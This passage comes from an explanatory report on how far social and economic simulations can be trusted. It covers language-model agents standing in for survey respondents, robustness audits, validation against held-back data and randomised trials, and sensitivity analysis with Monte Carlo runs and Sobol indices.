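| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

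Demographic facts were barely more useful than knowing the most common answer, while an interview or a survey added about ten points of accuracy. The interview could probably be much shorter, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random.

People often quote a figure of 85% from the first version of this study, as Imam (2026) does in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. On the current numbers, the interview agents would score 87% by this measure, but always giving the most common answer would score 75%. A commissioner who sees a percentage like this should ask what the simplest guess would have scored.

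The agents did worse in the economic games, where money was involved. None of them was meaningfully more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone, and the interviews didn't help. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that people may reveal their values in interviews but not how they act on those values when something is at stake. This is a serious limitation for policy work, because councils usually want to know what residents will do.

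Companies already sell these simulations. Park co-founded one of them, Simile. Another, Aaru, simulated the 2024 US presidential election and had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead of Donald Trump, who won. Many conventional polls showed the same, so this one error is weak evidence that simulated voters are less useful than real ones in a poll. But simulating more voters would not have corrected the error if the language model was wrong about all of them in the same direction.

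### Larger populations

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of Hong Kong, created profiles of 500 million households from survey data and used 12 million of them in its largest experiment. Each household wanted to make a purchase and could postpone it, borrow half the price, or borrow all of it. A language model chose for each household twice, once with the price and the credit limit both at 20,000 yuan and once with both at 30,000. An ordinary accounting program then calculated each household's cash and debt for the following year. The experiment took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. With the higher price and limit, households spent 2,887 yuan more on average, and the share that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points.

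These figures are much less certain than 12 million households might suggest. The team had trained its model on 2.9 million survey answers and tested it on others. It predicted 74.6% of them correctly, but always giving the most common answer to each question would have got 71.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger general-purpose model, managed 69.3% on a sample of the same questions. (Accuracy favours safe guesses. On a measure that gives rarer answers more weight, large general-purpose models did beat the most common answer.)

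The choice of language had a much larger effect. In a smaller test based on 207 household records, the team raised the price and credit limit by half and described the situation to the same model in English and in Chinese. Average spending rose by 17,148 yuan in English and by 1,194 yuan in Chinese, although the households and their finances were identical. The experiment with 12 million households used English, and its size doesn't show which language gives the right answer.

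The team also compared forecasts from a larger version of its model with the actual yearly spending of 1,060 households. The model's typical error was 3.4% lower than that of a model with perfectly rational households, but its average forecast was about 20% too low.

A large simulation can still be useful when its numbers are unreliable. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulated an emergency at a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 people. A conventional program moved the crowd, and a small language model made a decision for a person only when their situation changed, such as after a new announcement. Most rounds took about a second, so planners could move an exit or reword an announcement and immediately see what happened.

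Five of the university's emergency planners tried the simulation. One noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium, even with a gunman inside, because there was only one accessible exit. The team had never raised this in its earlier tabletop exercises. The planners could confirm the problem on a map, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the simulated agents behave like real people.

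The simulated casualty counts depend on how the agents behave, and the planners found faults in that behavior. In the shooting scenario, agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner interviewed them and found that they were trying to reach agreement within their group before moving. Another planner complained that the agents' answers were too similar.

### When the layout of a profile changes the result

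In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether even the layout of a profile matters. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The game lasted ten rounds. Every profile described the same strategic player, who wanted as many points as possible, in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

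With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph. Changing the layout made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only the DeepSeek model would have suggested that layout doesn't matter.

Ye and colleagues describe this as a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow as agents react to one another. Their own results suggest that agents don't need to react to one another for large differences to appear. When GPT-5.2 played an opponent that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2 points a round more than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating against that opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the table agents must have defected, and the paragraph agents cooperated, in practically every round.

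Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, while changing how the program presented earlier rounds made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which changes would matter.

In a proposed audit scheme called TRAILS, the modeller writes down the claim the simulation is meant to support, chooses which features to vary, and decides beforehand which results would still support the claim. Some of these features, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions, affect only how the program presents the same information to the language model. If changing one of them overturns the result, the result depended on an arbitrary choice in how the program was written.

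Other features are design choices, such as the language model, the agents' memory and who can talk to whom. Some of these correspond to real differences between societies. When Ye and colleagues started a simulation of 100 social media users with a slightly more like-minded network, the share of exchanges between people on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks may differ in the same way. Sensitivity to such differences limits where the claim applies but doesn't discredit it.

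Their main rule is that stronger claims need stronger audits. A council that only wants agents to suggest possible objections to a lawn-watering ban should check that the objections don't all come from one prompt, one run or one model. To claim that people ignore the ban because they see their neighbours doing so, it should also vary the agents' memories, their contacts and the way it measures compliance. Choosing a policy based on the simulation requires the most thorough audit, especially if a mistake could do serious harm.

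The number of runs in an audit like this grows quickly. Testing every combination of three layouts, three ways of describing the situation and four language models, with 30 runs per combination, takes 1,080 runs. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing the features most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones were not tested. A result can pass the audit and still be wrong, because different language models may make the same mistake.

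Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that validation is the field's central unsolved problem. Bin Tareaf (2026) reports in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* that they criticise researchers for often judging simulations by whether the conversations are believable, without comparing the agents' behaviour with that of real people. Ye and colleagues report that Larooij and Törnberg also think language models make agents more lifelike but introduce new uncertainties, such as cultural bias and sensitivity to wording.

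Bin Tareaf tried to address some of these criticisms in 991 simulations of social networks with 100 agents each, using six topics and six language models. When the agents' personalities were more varied, their opinions were more spread out but less divided into separate camps. One measure had given different results in different models, but having the agents discuss a neutral topic showed that this came from the models' answering habits rather than real disagreement about polarisation. Such checks can remove false findings, but they can't establish that real people with the same mix of personalities would behave like the agents.

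### Agents that are too alike

Simulated people also tend to differ from one another less than real people do. Bisbee and co-authors found in 2024 that simulated survey answers could match broad averages while varying too little (cited in Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*). In Park and colleagues' study, the answers of agents given only demographic facts had 70% of the spread of real people's answers. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

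In the S²-MAS experiment, the model postponed the purchase under both credit limits for all 2,364,307 households whose decision maker was 65 or older. In a real population of that size, at least a few older people would surely have bought something.

Too little variation among simulated people can ruin a policy comparison even when their average is right. Suppose each household stops watering its lawn once the price of water passes a personal limit. The real and simulated limits both average £3 a unit, but the real ones are spread evenly between £1 and £5, while the simulated ones are all between £2.80 and £3.20.

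| Price per unit | Real households that stop | Simulated households that stop |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 25% | 0% |
| £3 | 50% | 50% |
| £4 | 75% | 100% |

If the council needs a quarter of households to stop, a price of £2 is enough for real households. In the simulation, £2 has no effect and the council would have to charge £2.90 to reach a quarter, but at that price almost half of the real households would stop.

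### Training on human data

One remedy is to train the language model on what real people said or did. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it would be tested on. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and its answers varied more than the untrained agents' did. It reached only 62.2% when trained on demographic facts and answers alone, so it needed the detailed information about each person as well as the training. Even the better version gave nearly everyone the same answer in the economic games. The method also requires real answers to the question being asked, which a council won't have for a new proposal.

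In a similar study, Xia and colleagues used survey answers from 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations. They added to each profile the tenant's likely worries, such as a higher rent or having to move out temporarily, and what the tenant hoped to gain. This consistently improved the predictions, with and without training. A demographic profile would leave out most of these reasons for refusing a renovation.

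Modellers can also start from a real survey result and have a language model adjust it. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, not on interviews or individual records. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a group, such as young women, will differ from it. On new questions, mostly from survey series it had seen in training, its error was 12% lower than that of a simple statistical model that assumes each group differs from the national result as it usually does.

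Imam's company sells simulations based on this model, but the paper also reports a separate test in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better. Both models received the same national results, and on new questions the specialised model put an average of 4.7% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A commissioner who has a good real survey to start from may therefore not need a specially trained model.

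Decision models, a newer alternative, take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer instead of text. A decision model might give a household a 60% chance of saving and a 40% chance of spending, whereas a language model asked repeatedly might output "save" every time. Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models on three human datasets. The four decision models that led on general benchmarks reproduced the variation between people better than the language models did on all three datasets.

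The first set came from a US survey about how households would react to a 10% rise or fall in earnings. All but two of the language models matched the real spread of answers less well than giving each of the seven options an equal chance. The second came from a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the choices of the real applicants and the best decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other. The language models switched abruptly, much like the simulated households in the water-price example.

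In the third set, a group of economic games, the language models were better at picking the most common human choice. Some scored higher than real people, because no one can outscore a model that always gives the most common answer. They were still worse at reproducing the full range of choices.

Decision models are also cheap. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people over 50 periods would cost $3–9 with the cheapest of the four leading models, compared with $400–600 for some of the language models. However, two of the three data sets are American, and all three existed before the models were trained, so the models may have seen the results. Between 25% and 30% of the real job applicants had chosen at random because they weren't paying attention. The researchers removed this effect before making the comparison, and the models hardly showed it. This matters in practice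 because, for example, some residents won't read a letter from their council.

### Surveys, experiments and new policies

The evidence now supports using these simulations to estimate average answers to familiar kinds of survey question, especially when the modeller has real survey data to start from. A council could use a simulation to find confusing questions in a draft survey, or to estimate how an age group that its last survey barely covered would answer. It should still ask a sample of real residents when a wrong estimate would have serious consequences.

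There is also good evidence that language models can predict which of several known types of experiment will have a larger effect. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues used, the agents' effects correlated closely with the real ones (0.92, where 1 is perfect), although five is a small sample. Saxena and colleagues cite work by Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) showing that such predictions can remain accurate for studies published after the model's training data ended, which makes it less likely that the models are only remembering results.

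The agents' estimates of effect size are much less reliable. The typical estimate was 4.9 times too large when agents were given interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times too large when they were given only demographic facts. In one experiment the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic agents produced a statistically significant one. A council could reasonably use agents to choose which three of ten leaflets to test on real residents, but it shouldn't use them to predict how much water the best leaflet will save.

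Evidence for simulations of interacting societies is weak, partly because researchers often measure success inside the simulation. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on data from Twitter users. The agents correctly predicted what kind of action a user would take 65.6% of the time, up from 60.6% before training. An algorithm then learned which posts to recommend so that people with opposing views would interact without abuse. In the simulation, the share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4% to 56%.

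That is a large improvement, but all the users who responded to the algorithm were simulated. An algorithm trained this way can learn to exploit quirks of simulated users that real users don't share. Huang and colleagues also simulated opinion on abortion after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and judged the result realistic because opinion changed as they expected. Comparing the result with opinion polls from those months would have been a better test.

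Predictions about new policies are even harder to check, because there is no outcome to compare them with until someone tries the policy. Imam simulated a planned closure of part of a metro line, using 1,425 simulated riders to represent about 28,300 residents. A standard formula from transport planning predicted that 9.3% of riders would change their behaviour, for example by driving or travelling less. Imam's model predicted 11.8% when it started from that formula and 45% when it didn't. Without the formula, its predictions also barely changed with the length of the delay. The more believable forecast therefore depends heavily on the older formula. Imam recorded a digital fingerprint of the forecast and its scoring rule before seeing any outcome data, so that others can check the forecast against what riders actually do.

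## Testing whether the model can be believed

Anyone can check the metro forecast once the line closes, but most people who commission a simulation have to decide before they see an outcome, so they must judge the model on other evidence. Verification means checking that the program does what its builders intended. Validation means testing whether the model is accurate enough for its use. It helps to know which of these the evidence comes from, because a program can work exactly as intended and still give a badly wrong picture of the town.

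### Checking the code

The town's water model is easy to verify because it has a formula. At 2% growth the formula gives 20.5 years, so a program that moves one year at a time should report the shortage in year 21. Any other answer means the code has a mistake. Larger models have no formula for the whole model, but programmers can still test them on cases with a known answer. With growth set to zero, the town should never run short. In a simulated economy, every payment by a household or firm should appear as someone else's income.

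*When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who concluded that public debt above 90% of GDP was unsafe for a country. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts later found a coding error in the work, and also objected to the data the economists had left out and to how they averaged countries. By then the 90% figure was part of the argument over austerity, which continued after the correction. If a fairly simple statistical calculation had a coding error, a simulation with thousands of lines of code probably has errors too.

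Programs with language-model agents need an extra check, because something as minor as the layout of a profile can change how the agents behave, even when the code works as intended.

Verification is still easier than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that programmers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions. They were writing about physical events, for which laboratories can often supply the missing data, but people who simulate societies can seldom get data this way.

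### Why nobody can prove a model true

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can validate a model of any natural system in the sense that many agencies understood the term. The Department of Energy, one of these agencies, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". One of the paper's main examples was Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury nuclear waste.

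Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, everything that bears on the conclusion is stated. In an open system, such as the water under a mountain, some of that information is missing. Hydrologists measure the rock at a few boreholes and infer the rest, because drilling enough holes to know the rock completely would destroy the site they are studying.

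In an open system, a failed prediction shows something is wrong but often not which assumption is at fault. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out or a different model may fit equally well. The paper compares this to a person who promises to stay home and work if it rains. Finding that person at home doesn't show that it is raining, since they might also work at home on a sunny day.

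A model that fits past data may still predict the future poorly. In a footnote, Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of groundwater models years later against what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Some were based on a mistaken idea of what was underground, and in other cases conditions changed in ways the modellers hadn't anticipated.

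"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) concludes that observations can confirm a model only partially, and more strongly as the number and variety of successful predictions grow. The paper favors describing a model's fit as good, fair or poor over calling the model "validated", because people stop asking questions once they hear that word.

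The logic is sound, but they acknowledge that it applies to every scientific hypothesis, including the ones engineers rely on to build bridges. It therefore can't justify rejecting a particular model, though it is a good reason not to accept the word "validated" when nobody says what the model is valid for.

### Accurate enough for what?

Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and a third group thought a model could only be shown to be invalid. Nobody can show that a model is true, but people can test whether its errors are small enough for a stated purpose. Much of the disagreement disappears if validation means only this test.

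How accurate the model needs to be depends on how close its forecast is to the point where the decision would change. Suppose the town's council reviews its plans every five years. The reservoir takes 15 years to build, so the council can leave the decision to the next review as long as the shortage is more than 20 years away. If the model puts the shortage 41 years away, it could be wrong by 20 years without changing the decision, but if it puts the shortage 21 years away, an error of two years could change it.

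Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Modellers who can't meet a standard may relax it until they can, so it matters who decides what is acceptable. One team at Yucca Mountain proposed that its models need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules, which leaves open whether the rules were adequate.

To address the first objection, the commissioner should write down the largest tolerable error before the modeller runs the test. Modelling cannot resolve the second objection. If the town's rules allow too small a reserve for droughts, no test of the water model will reveal it.

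In principle, US courts have a standard of this kind. According to *Policy Issues Associated with Using Simulation to Assess Environmental Impacts* (Uchitel and Tanana, 2014), judges should consider whether a technique has a known error rate. In practice, they often defer to a government agency's model because they don't feel able to assess it, and some assume that a model must be correct because it is mathematical. Oreskes and her co-authors cite one exception, *Ohio v. EPA*, in which a federal appeals court ruled against the government for making no effort to find out how reliable its model was.

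Measuring a model's error rate requires comparing the model with reality, and a bad model can pass some comparisons much more easily than others.

### Looking right and fitting the past

The weakest test is to show the results to people who know the subject and ask whether they look right. This catches obvious errors, as when the emergency planners noticed simulated students gathering in orderly groups during a shooting. But experts often share the beliefs that went into the model, so they may accept a wrong result because it is familiar, or reject a correct one because it surprises them.

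The modeller can make the test harder by mixing simulated records with real ones and asking the experts to pick out the fakes. If they can't, the test shows only that the records look realistic. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn against ever judging a simulation solely by how realistic it looks or how plausible its principles are.

Reproducing the past is a somewhat harder test, but a model with enough adjustable parameters can overfit, and models have usually been calibrated on the same data. Thompson and Smith point out that a good fit to old data is weak evidence that a model is adequate, while a bad fit can be strong evidence that it isn't. A commissioner should still ask for the comparison and look first at where the model's output departs from the historical record.

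### Predicting data the modeller hasn't used

A fairer test is to hold some data back. The modeller might calibrate the model on data up to 2015, for example, and then use it to predict 2016 to 2020 without changing it further.

The last condition is the hardest to keep. Oreskes and colleagues observe that when hydrologists compared a calibrated model with the held-back data, it usually fitted poorly, so they adjusted the model again until it matched. The held-back data had then become part of the calibration and could no longer test the model.

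Luck can make a test on held-back data just as misleading, even if no one adjusts a parameter. Suppose a model has no skill and guesses whether the economy will speed up or slow down in each of five quarters. It has a 3% chance of getting all five right. If a team tries 20 such models, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 47%, and the team will be tempted to present that one. A commissioner should therefore ask both how well the final version did on the held-back data and how many versions the team tested on it.

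It can be hard to tell whether the data used to test a language model were also in its training data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that most of the encouraging evidence for simulated individuals comes from known surveys and experiments, which the model may have been trained on. The researchers therefore ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and registered their plans in advance.

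Testing a model's forecasts against events that haven't happened yet ensures that the model wasn't trained on the outcomes. But people may act on a forecast before the outcome is known. If they heed a warning and the predicted harm doesn't occur, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or their response prevented the harm.

### Beating a simple rival

A 2% error means little until someone compares it with the error of a simple method. Thompson and Smith give the example of a weather forecast for this date next year. Meteorologists could run their models that far ahead, but the result would be less informative than a list of past temperatures for the same date.

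Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, ran this kind of test on the model behind the Austrian software described earlier. They set it to the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters, from the start of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019, and ran it up to 12 quarters ahead. They averaged 500 runs from each starting point, compared the result with the official figures, and did the same comparison for several standard models. The table gives the typical error in forecasts of GDP. (It is the root mean squared error, which squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so that large misses count for more.)

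| Forecasting model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression, which predicts eight economic series from the latest values of all eight | 0.45% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Autoregression, which predicts GDP growth from its own latest value | 0.52% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Error-correction model, which predicts each series from how far the series have strayed from their usual relationships | 0.40% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
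| Equilibrium model of the kind central banks use | 0.51% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Agent-based model | 0.51% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The agent-based model's error was 13% larger than the vector autoregression's at one quarter, but 26% smaller at one year and 49% smaller at three years. At three years, however, a one-line equation that uses only GDP data did just as well as the agent-based model. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that vector autoregressions with too many parameters tend to forecast poorly and that the one-line equation is hard to beat. When a complex model is said to have beaten "a standard benchmark", it is worth asking how it did against the simplest one.

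None of the agent-based model's gains or losses on GDP was statistically significant. Ten years of data contain only three separate three-year periods, so even halving the error could be luck. Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) claimed in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, an earlier version of the work, that the model could "significantly outperform" its rivals in the long run. By 2023 the team claimed only that it could compete with them, which the table supports.

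The test was also easier than real forecasting. The team used final, revised figures, but a real forecaster would have to wait four or five years for Austria's tables of what industries buy from one another. The test period ran from after the 2008 financial crisis to just before the pandemic, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model forecasts during a severe shock.

In a further test, the team gave the models the actual path of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error fell from 3.0% to about 1.3%, so much of the original error came from inputs the model isn't designed to explain. Part of the improvement is automatic, because those three items are components of GDP. This test is easy to ask for, and it separates a bad model from a good model with bad inputs.

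According to *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), nobody had tried to compare a large agent-based model of an economy with standard ones in this way. The agent-based model matched the standard ones. That is a respectable result because it also simulates 62 industries and every household, so it can produce forecasts for a single industry, which a one-line equation can't.

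But the one-line equation contains no taxes, banks or households. If it forecasts GDP as well as the agent-based model does, then the agent-based model's accurate forecasts are very weak evidence that it represents taxes, banks and households correctly. A government that wants to know what a tax cut would do therefore needs to test the model in another way.

### Predicting what an intervention changes

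The most demanding test of a model is to predict how much difference an action makes. To check the prediction, we need to know what would have happened without the action, which ordinary data don't record. A randomised trial comes close to showing this because people are assigned to the programme at random, so the results for those left out show what would probably have happened to the others without it.

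Economists have long used trials to check cheaper methods. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* describes how Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American employment programme from the mid-1970s. The trial had found that the programme raised earnings by about $900 a year. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with one drawn from national surveys and tried to reproduce the $900 estimate using the statistical methods of the time. He ended by warning policymakers that estimates made without trials might contain "large and unknown biases" (quoted in Imbens and Xu, 2024).

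In November 2026, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. They had records of 105,216 people in job-training programmes and the income tax records of American adults from 1999 to 2025. Using data on people who had not joined a programme, they trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from past work, age, neighbourhood and similar facts. They then compared what each participant earned with what the model predicted that person would have earned without the training. They also corrected for some kinds of people being more likely to join.

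The "twin" in the title is a statistical model's prediction of one person's earnings. The model doesn't simulate workers competing for jobs or employers deciding whom to hire, so its success is no evidence that agent-based models or populations of language-model agents work. The same method of testing can be applied to those simulations, though.

Chetty and his co-authors measured how biased their predictions usually are. The predictions could be biased because people who sign up for training may be more motivated than their neighbours, and tax records don't show motivation. They took 37 randomised trials of 24 programmes, made their own estimate for each one, and compared the estimates with the trial results. For a programme without a trial, they can then give an estimate with an error range based on those differences.

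The differences can't serve directly as the model's error, because trials have errors too. Even with random selection, one group may happen to include a few more people who would have found good jobs anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's estimates and the trials' estimates differ with a spread of $500 a year, and that chance in the trials accounts for $400 of spread. If the two kinds of error are independent, their squares add up, so the model's error is about $300:

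500² = 400² + 300²

The model would then be more accurate than a typical trial in this group, although it would look less accurate judged by the $500 gap alone. Now suppose it estimates that an untested programme raises earnings by $2,000 a year. If its estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the true figure probably lies within two spreads ($600) of that estimate, or between $1,400 and $2,600. That range is enough to justify a programme that needs to add $1,000 a year to pay for itself, but not one that needs to add $1,900.

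The $300 estimate is also uncertain, because with only 37 comparisons the measured spread of $500 could easily be 12% too high or too low. The model's error would be about $180 if the true spread were $440, and about $390 if it were $560. A test against three or four trials would give almost no information about the size of the error.

In the real study, the model's estimates had an error comparable to that of the trials themselves and 60% smaller than that of the older methods. Chetty and colleagues attribute the improvement to having more people and more facts about each of them. This accuracy matters because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American job-training programmes have ever had a trial. They also found that the same programme can have very different effects in different places and years, so an old trial from another city may be a poor guide. The paper discloses that Chetty leads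 an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

The error range applies only to programmes similar to the 37. It would not cover a plan to train half the workers in a city as electricians, because that would push down electricians' wages. Each trial involved too few people to show an effect like that. Simulations of whole societies are most useful for predicting such effects, which are also the hardest to check against trials.

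A council could still run a smaller version of this test on its water model. It would collect cases where other towns raised the price of water or banned lawn watering and somebody measured the effect. The modeller would predict each effect without seeing the result. Such cases are seldom randomised, so the comparison would be rougher, but it would test the model on the kind of prediction the council needs. In a similar test, language-model agents ranked the effects well but greatly exaggerated their size.

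### What nobody can test in time

All the stronger tests need outcomes, and for some questions the outcomes arrive too late or only once. Thompson and Smith call these climate-like tasks, as opposed to weather-like ones. A weather model that runs every six hours produces about 7,300 forecasts in five years, and forecasters can compare each one with the weather that followed. A projection for 2100 allows only one comparison, long after everyone has stopped using the model. Unprecedented policies pose a similar problem. When Thompson and Smith were writing, economists asking what would happen to the euro if Greece left it had no earlier departures to learn from.

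A model that predicts well over short periods can still be wrong over long ones, because errors in its structure can grow. Suppose the town adds 2,000 people every year, but its model assumes 2% growth. The model's population figure is exactly right after one year and 1.6% too high after ten, an error the council might blame on a poor census. After 50 years it is 35% too high.

Errors grow much faster in chaotic systems, where small differences multiply. The butterfly effect is the growth of small errors in the starting point. Thompson and Smith call the effect of slightly wrong equations the "Hawkmoth Effect". If a fault in the equations causes an initial error of 0.1%, and errors double every week, the forecast is off by about 100% after ten weeks, even from a perfect starting point. Modellers can allow for an uncertain starting point by running the model from many slightly different ones,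 but this doesn't help with a faulty equation, because every run uses the same equation.

Not every social model is chaotic, and Thompson and Smith accept that an imperfect model can remain informative for quite a long time. But it is difficult to find out how long that will be before relying on the model. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, for calculating GDP losses 200 years ahead, and says "No one has any idea" of the uncertainty in those figures.

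A modeller can partly test a model by starting it several decades in the past, using only what people knew then, and checking how long its results stay close to the record and what goes wrong first. If the results of a water model started in 1980 no longer match what happened in the town by 1995, nobody should rely on its results for 2060. A match up to today is weaker evidence than a failure, because the modeller built the model knowing how things had turned out.

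Modelers can also test the parts of a model separately. A trial in a few streets can show how households respond to a higher water price, even if no trial can show what the town will look like in 40 years. This leaves the connections between the parts untested, and critics of World3 mostly disputed those connections.

Testing a model in a different setting helps show whether it can be believed. Oreskes and colleagues argue for testing a model in varied conditions, including some quite unlike those at the site being studied, and disagree with the Yucca Mountain team, which thought this was a waste of money. For example, the Belgian test of the UK lockdown model showed that the model exaggerated how much firms would cut their orders from one another.

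A model's state can provide a warning while the model is in use. Thompson and Smith's forecasting systems show a "purple light" when the simulation enters conditions it has never explored or for which there are no data. Users then know not to read the output in the usual way. The light can't come on for something the model leaves out, such as a banking collapse in a model without banks.

Somebody has to estimate how likely the model is to miss something important, as the IPCC did in 2013. Its climate models gave a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of their results, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than many refinements to the models would make. Nobody can check the judgement before 2100, but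 it shows how much the people who know the models best trust them. A modeller who presents the 90% range without adjusting it assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

Sometimes it is better to decide without the model. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts were reliable several days ahead, early enough to help vulnerable people. Thompson and Smith expect that, as the work extends to other regions and hazards, some forecasts will contain almost no useful information. In those cases, the charities should decide on social, economic and practical grounds, even if the forecast is the best available.

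## Running many futures and finding what drives the result

A model can pass every available test and still give a different result for each plausible set of inputs. A modeller can run it many times with different inputs to find out how widely the results vary and which unknown inputs cause the variation.

### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation, used earlier for the coin tosses in the town's growth, also works for unknown inputs. The modeller gives each one a probability distribution, which describes its possible values and how likely they are. The computer draws a value for each of these inputs, runs the model, records the result and starts again with new draws.

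Suppose the town's yearly growth could be anything from 1% to 3%, and its water could supply 130,000 to 150,000 people, with every value in each range equally likely. One draw might be 2.3% growth and water for 141,000 people, which gives a shortage after 15 years. Another might be 1.2% and 134,000, which gives a shortage after about 25 years. Over many thousands of draws, the average time to a shortage is about 19 years, and in 37% of them the town runs short within the 15 years it takes to build a reservoir.

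With 1,000 draws, luck typically moves that 37% by about 1.5 percentage points, and with 4,000 draws by about half as much.

### Which input to investigate

Sobol indices can help the council choose between paying a demographer to study growth and paying a hydrologist to study the water supply. The mathematician Ilya Sobol published them in 1993, and free software such as *sensobol* (2021) now calculates them.

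The indices divide up the variance of the result, which measures how widely the runs spread around their average. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models* gives the two main formulas, where Y is the result, Xᵢ is one input, E is the average and Var is the variance. The inputs are independent of one another.

First-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

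Total index: Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To get the first-order index for growth, the modeller fixes growth at one value, averages the result over all possible supplies, and repeats this for other growth rates. At 1% growth the average time to a shortage is 34 years, and at 3% it is 11. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all the runs, which is 0.86. Fixing the supply instead gives averages between 14 and 23 years, and an index of 0.13.

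*Identifiability of the spatial SEIR-HCD model of COVID-19 propagation* (2024) describes an input's index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone could fix that input. The council should therefore hire the demographer.

The two indices add up to 0.99. The remaining 0.01 comes from interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, extra water for 10,000 people lasts longer in a town that grows slowly. The total index counts an input's own effect and all its interactions, so here it is 0.87 for growth and 0.14 for supply. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

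### When two inputs matter only together

Interaction has little effect in the town example, but in other models it can account for all the variation in the result. Suppose an investor's profit Y is A × B, where A is the number of shares held and B is the change in their price. A is negative if the investor has bet on a fall. A and B are independent, and both average zero.

A common way to test a model is to start from a central case and change one input at a time. In a model that multiplies an investor's number of shares by the change in price to get the profit, the central case might be no shares and no price change. Changing the number of shares to 100 leaves the profit at zero because the price hasn't moved. Changing the price rise to £5 also leaves it at zero because the investor has no shares. The modeller would conclude that neither input matters, yet with both changes the profit is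 £500.

The first-order indices are zero too. For any fixed number of shares, gains and losses cancel out on average:

E[Y | A] = A × E[B] = 0

These averages never vary, so A has a first-order index of 0, and so does B. To find A's total index, the modeller fixes B, the only other input. E[Y | B] is also always zero, so A's total index is 1 − 0 = 1. B's total index is also 1, so only the total indices show that both inputs matter.

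An article in Issues in Science and Technology criticises the UK Met Office's 2009 climate projections because only some of their assumptions were tested, and only one at a time. Someone commissioning a model should ask for total sensitivity indices, or at least for runs in which several inputs change together.

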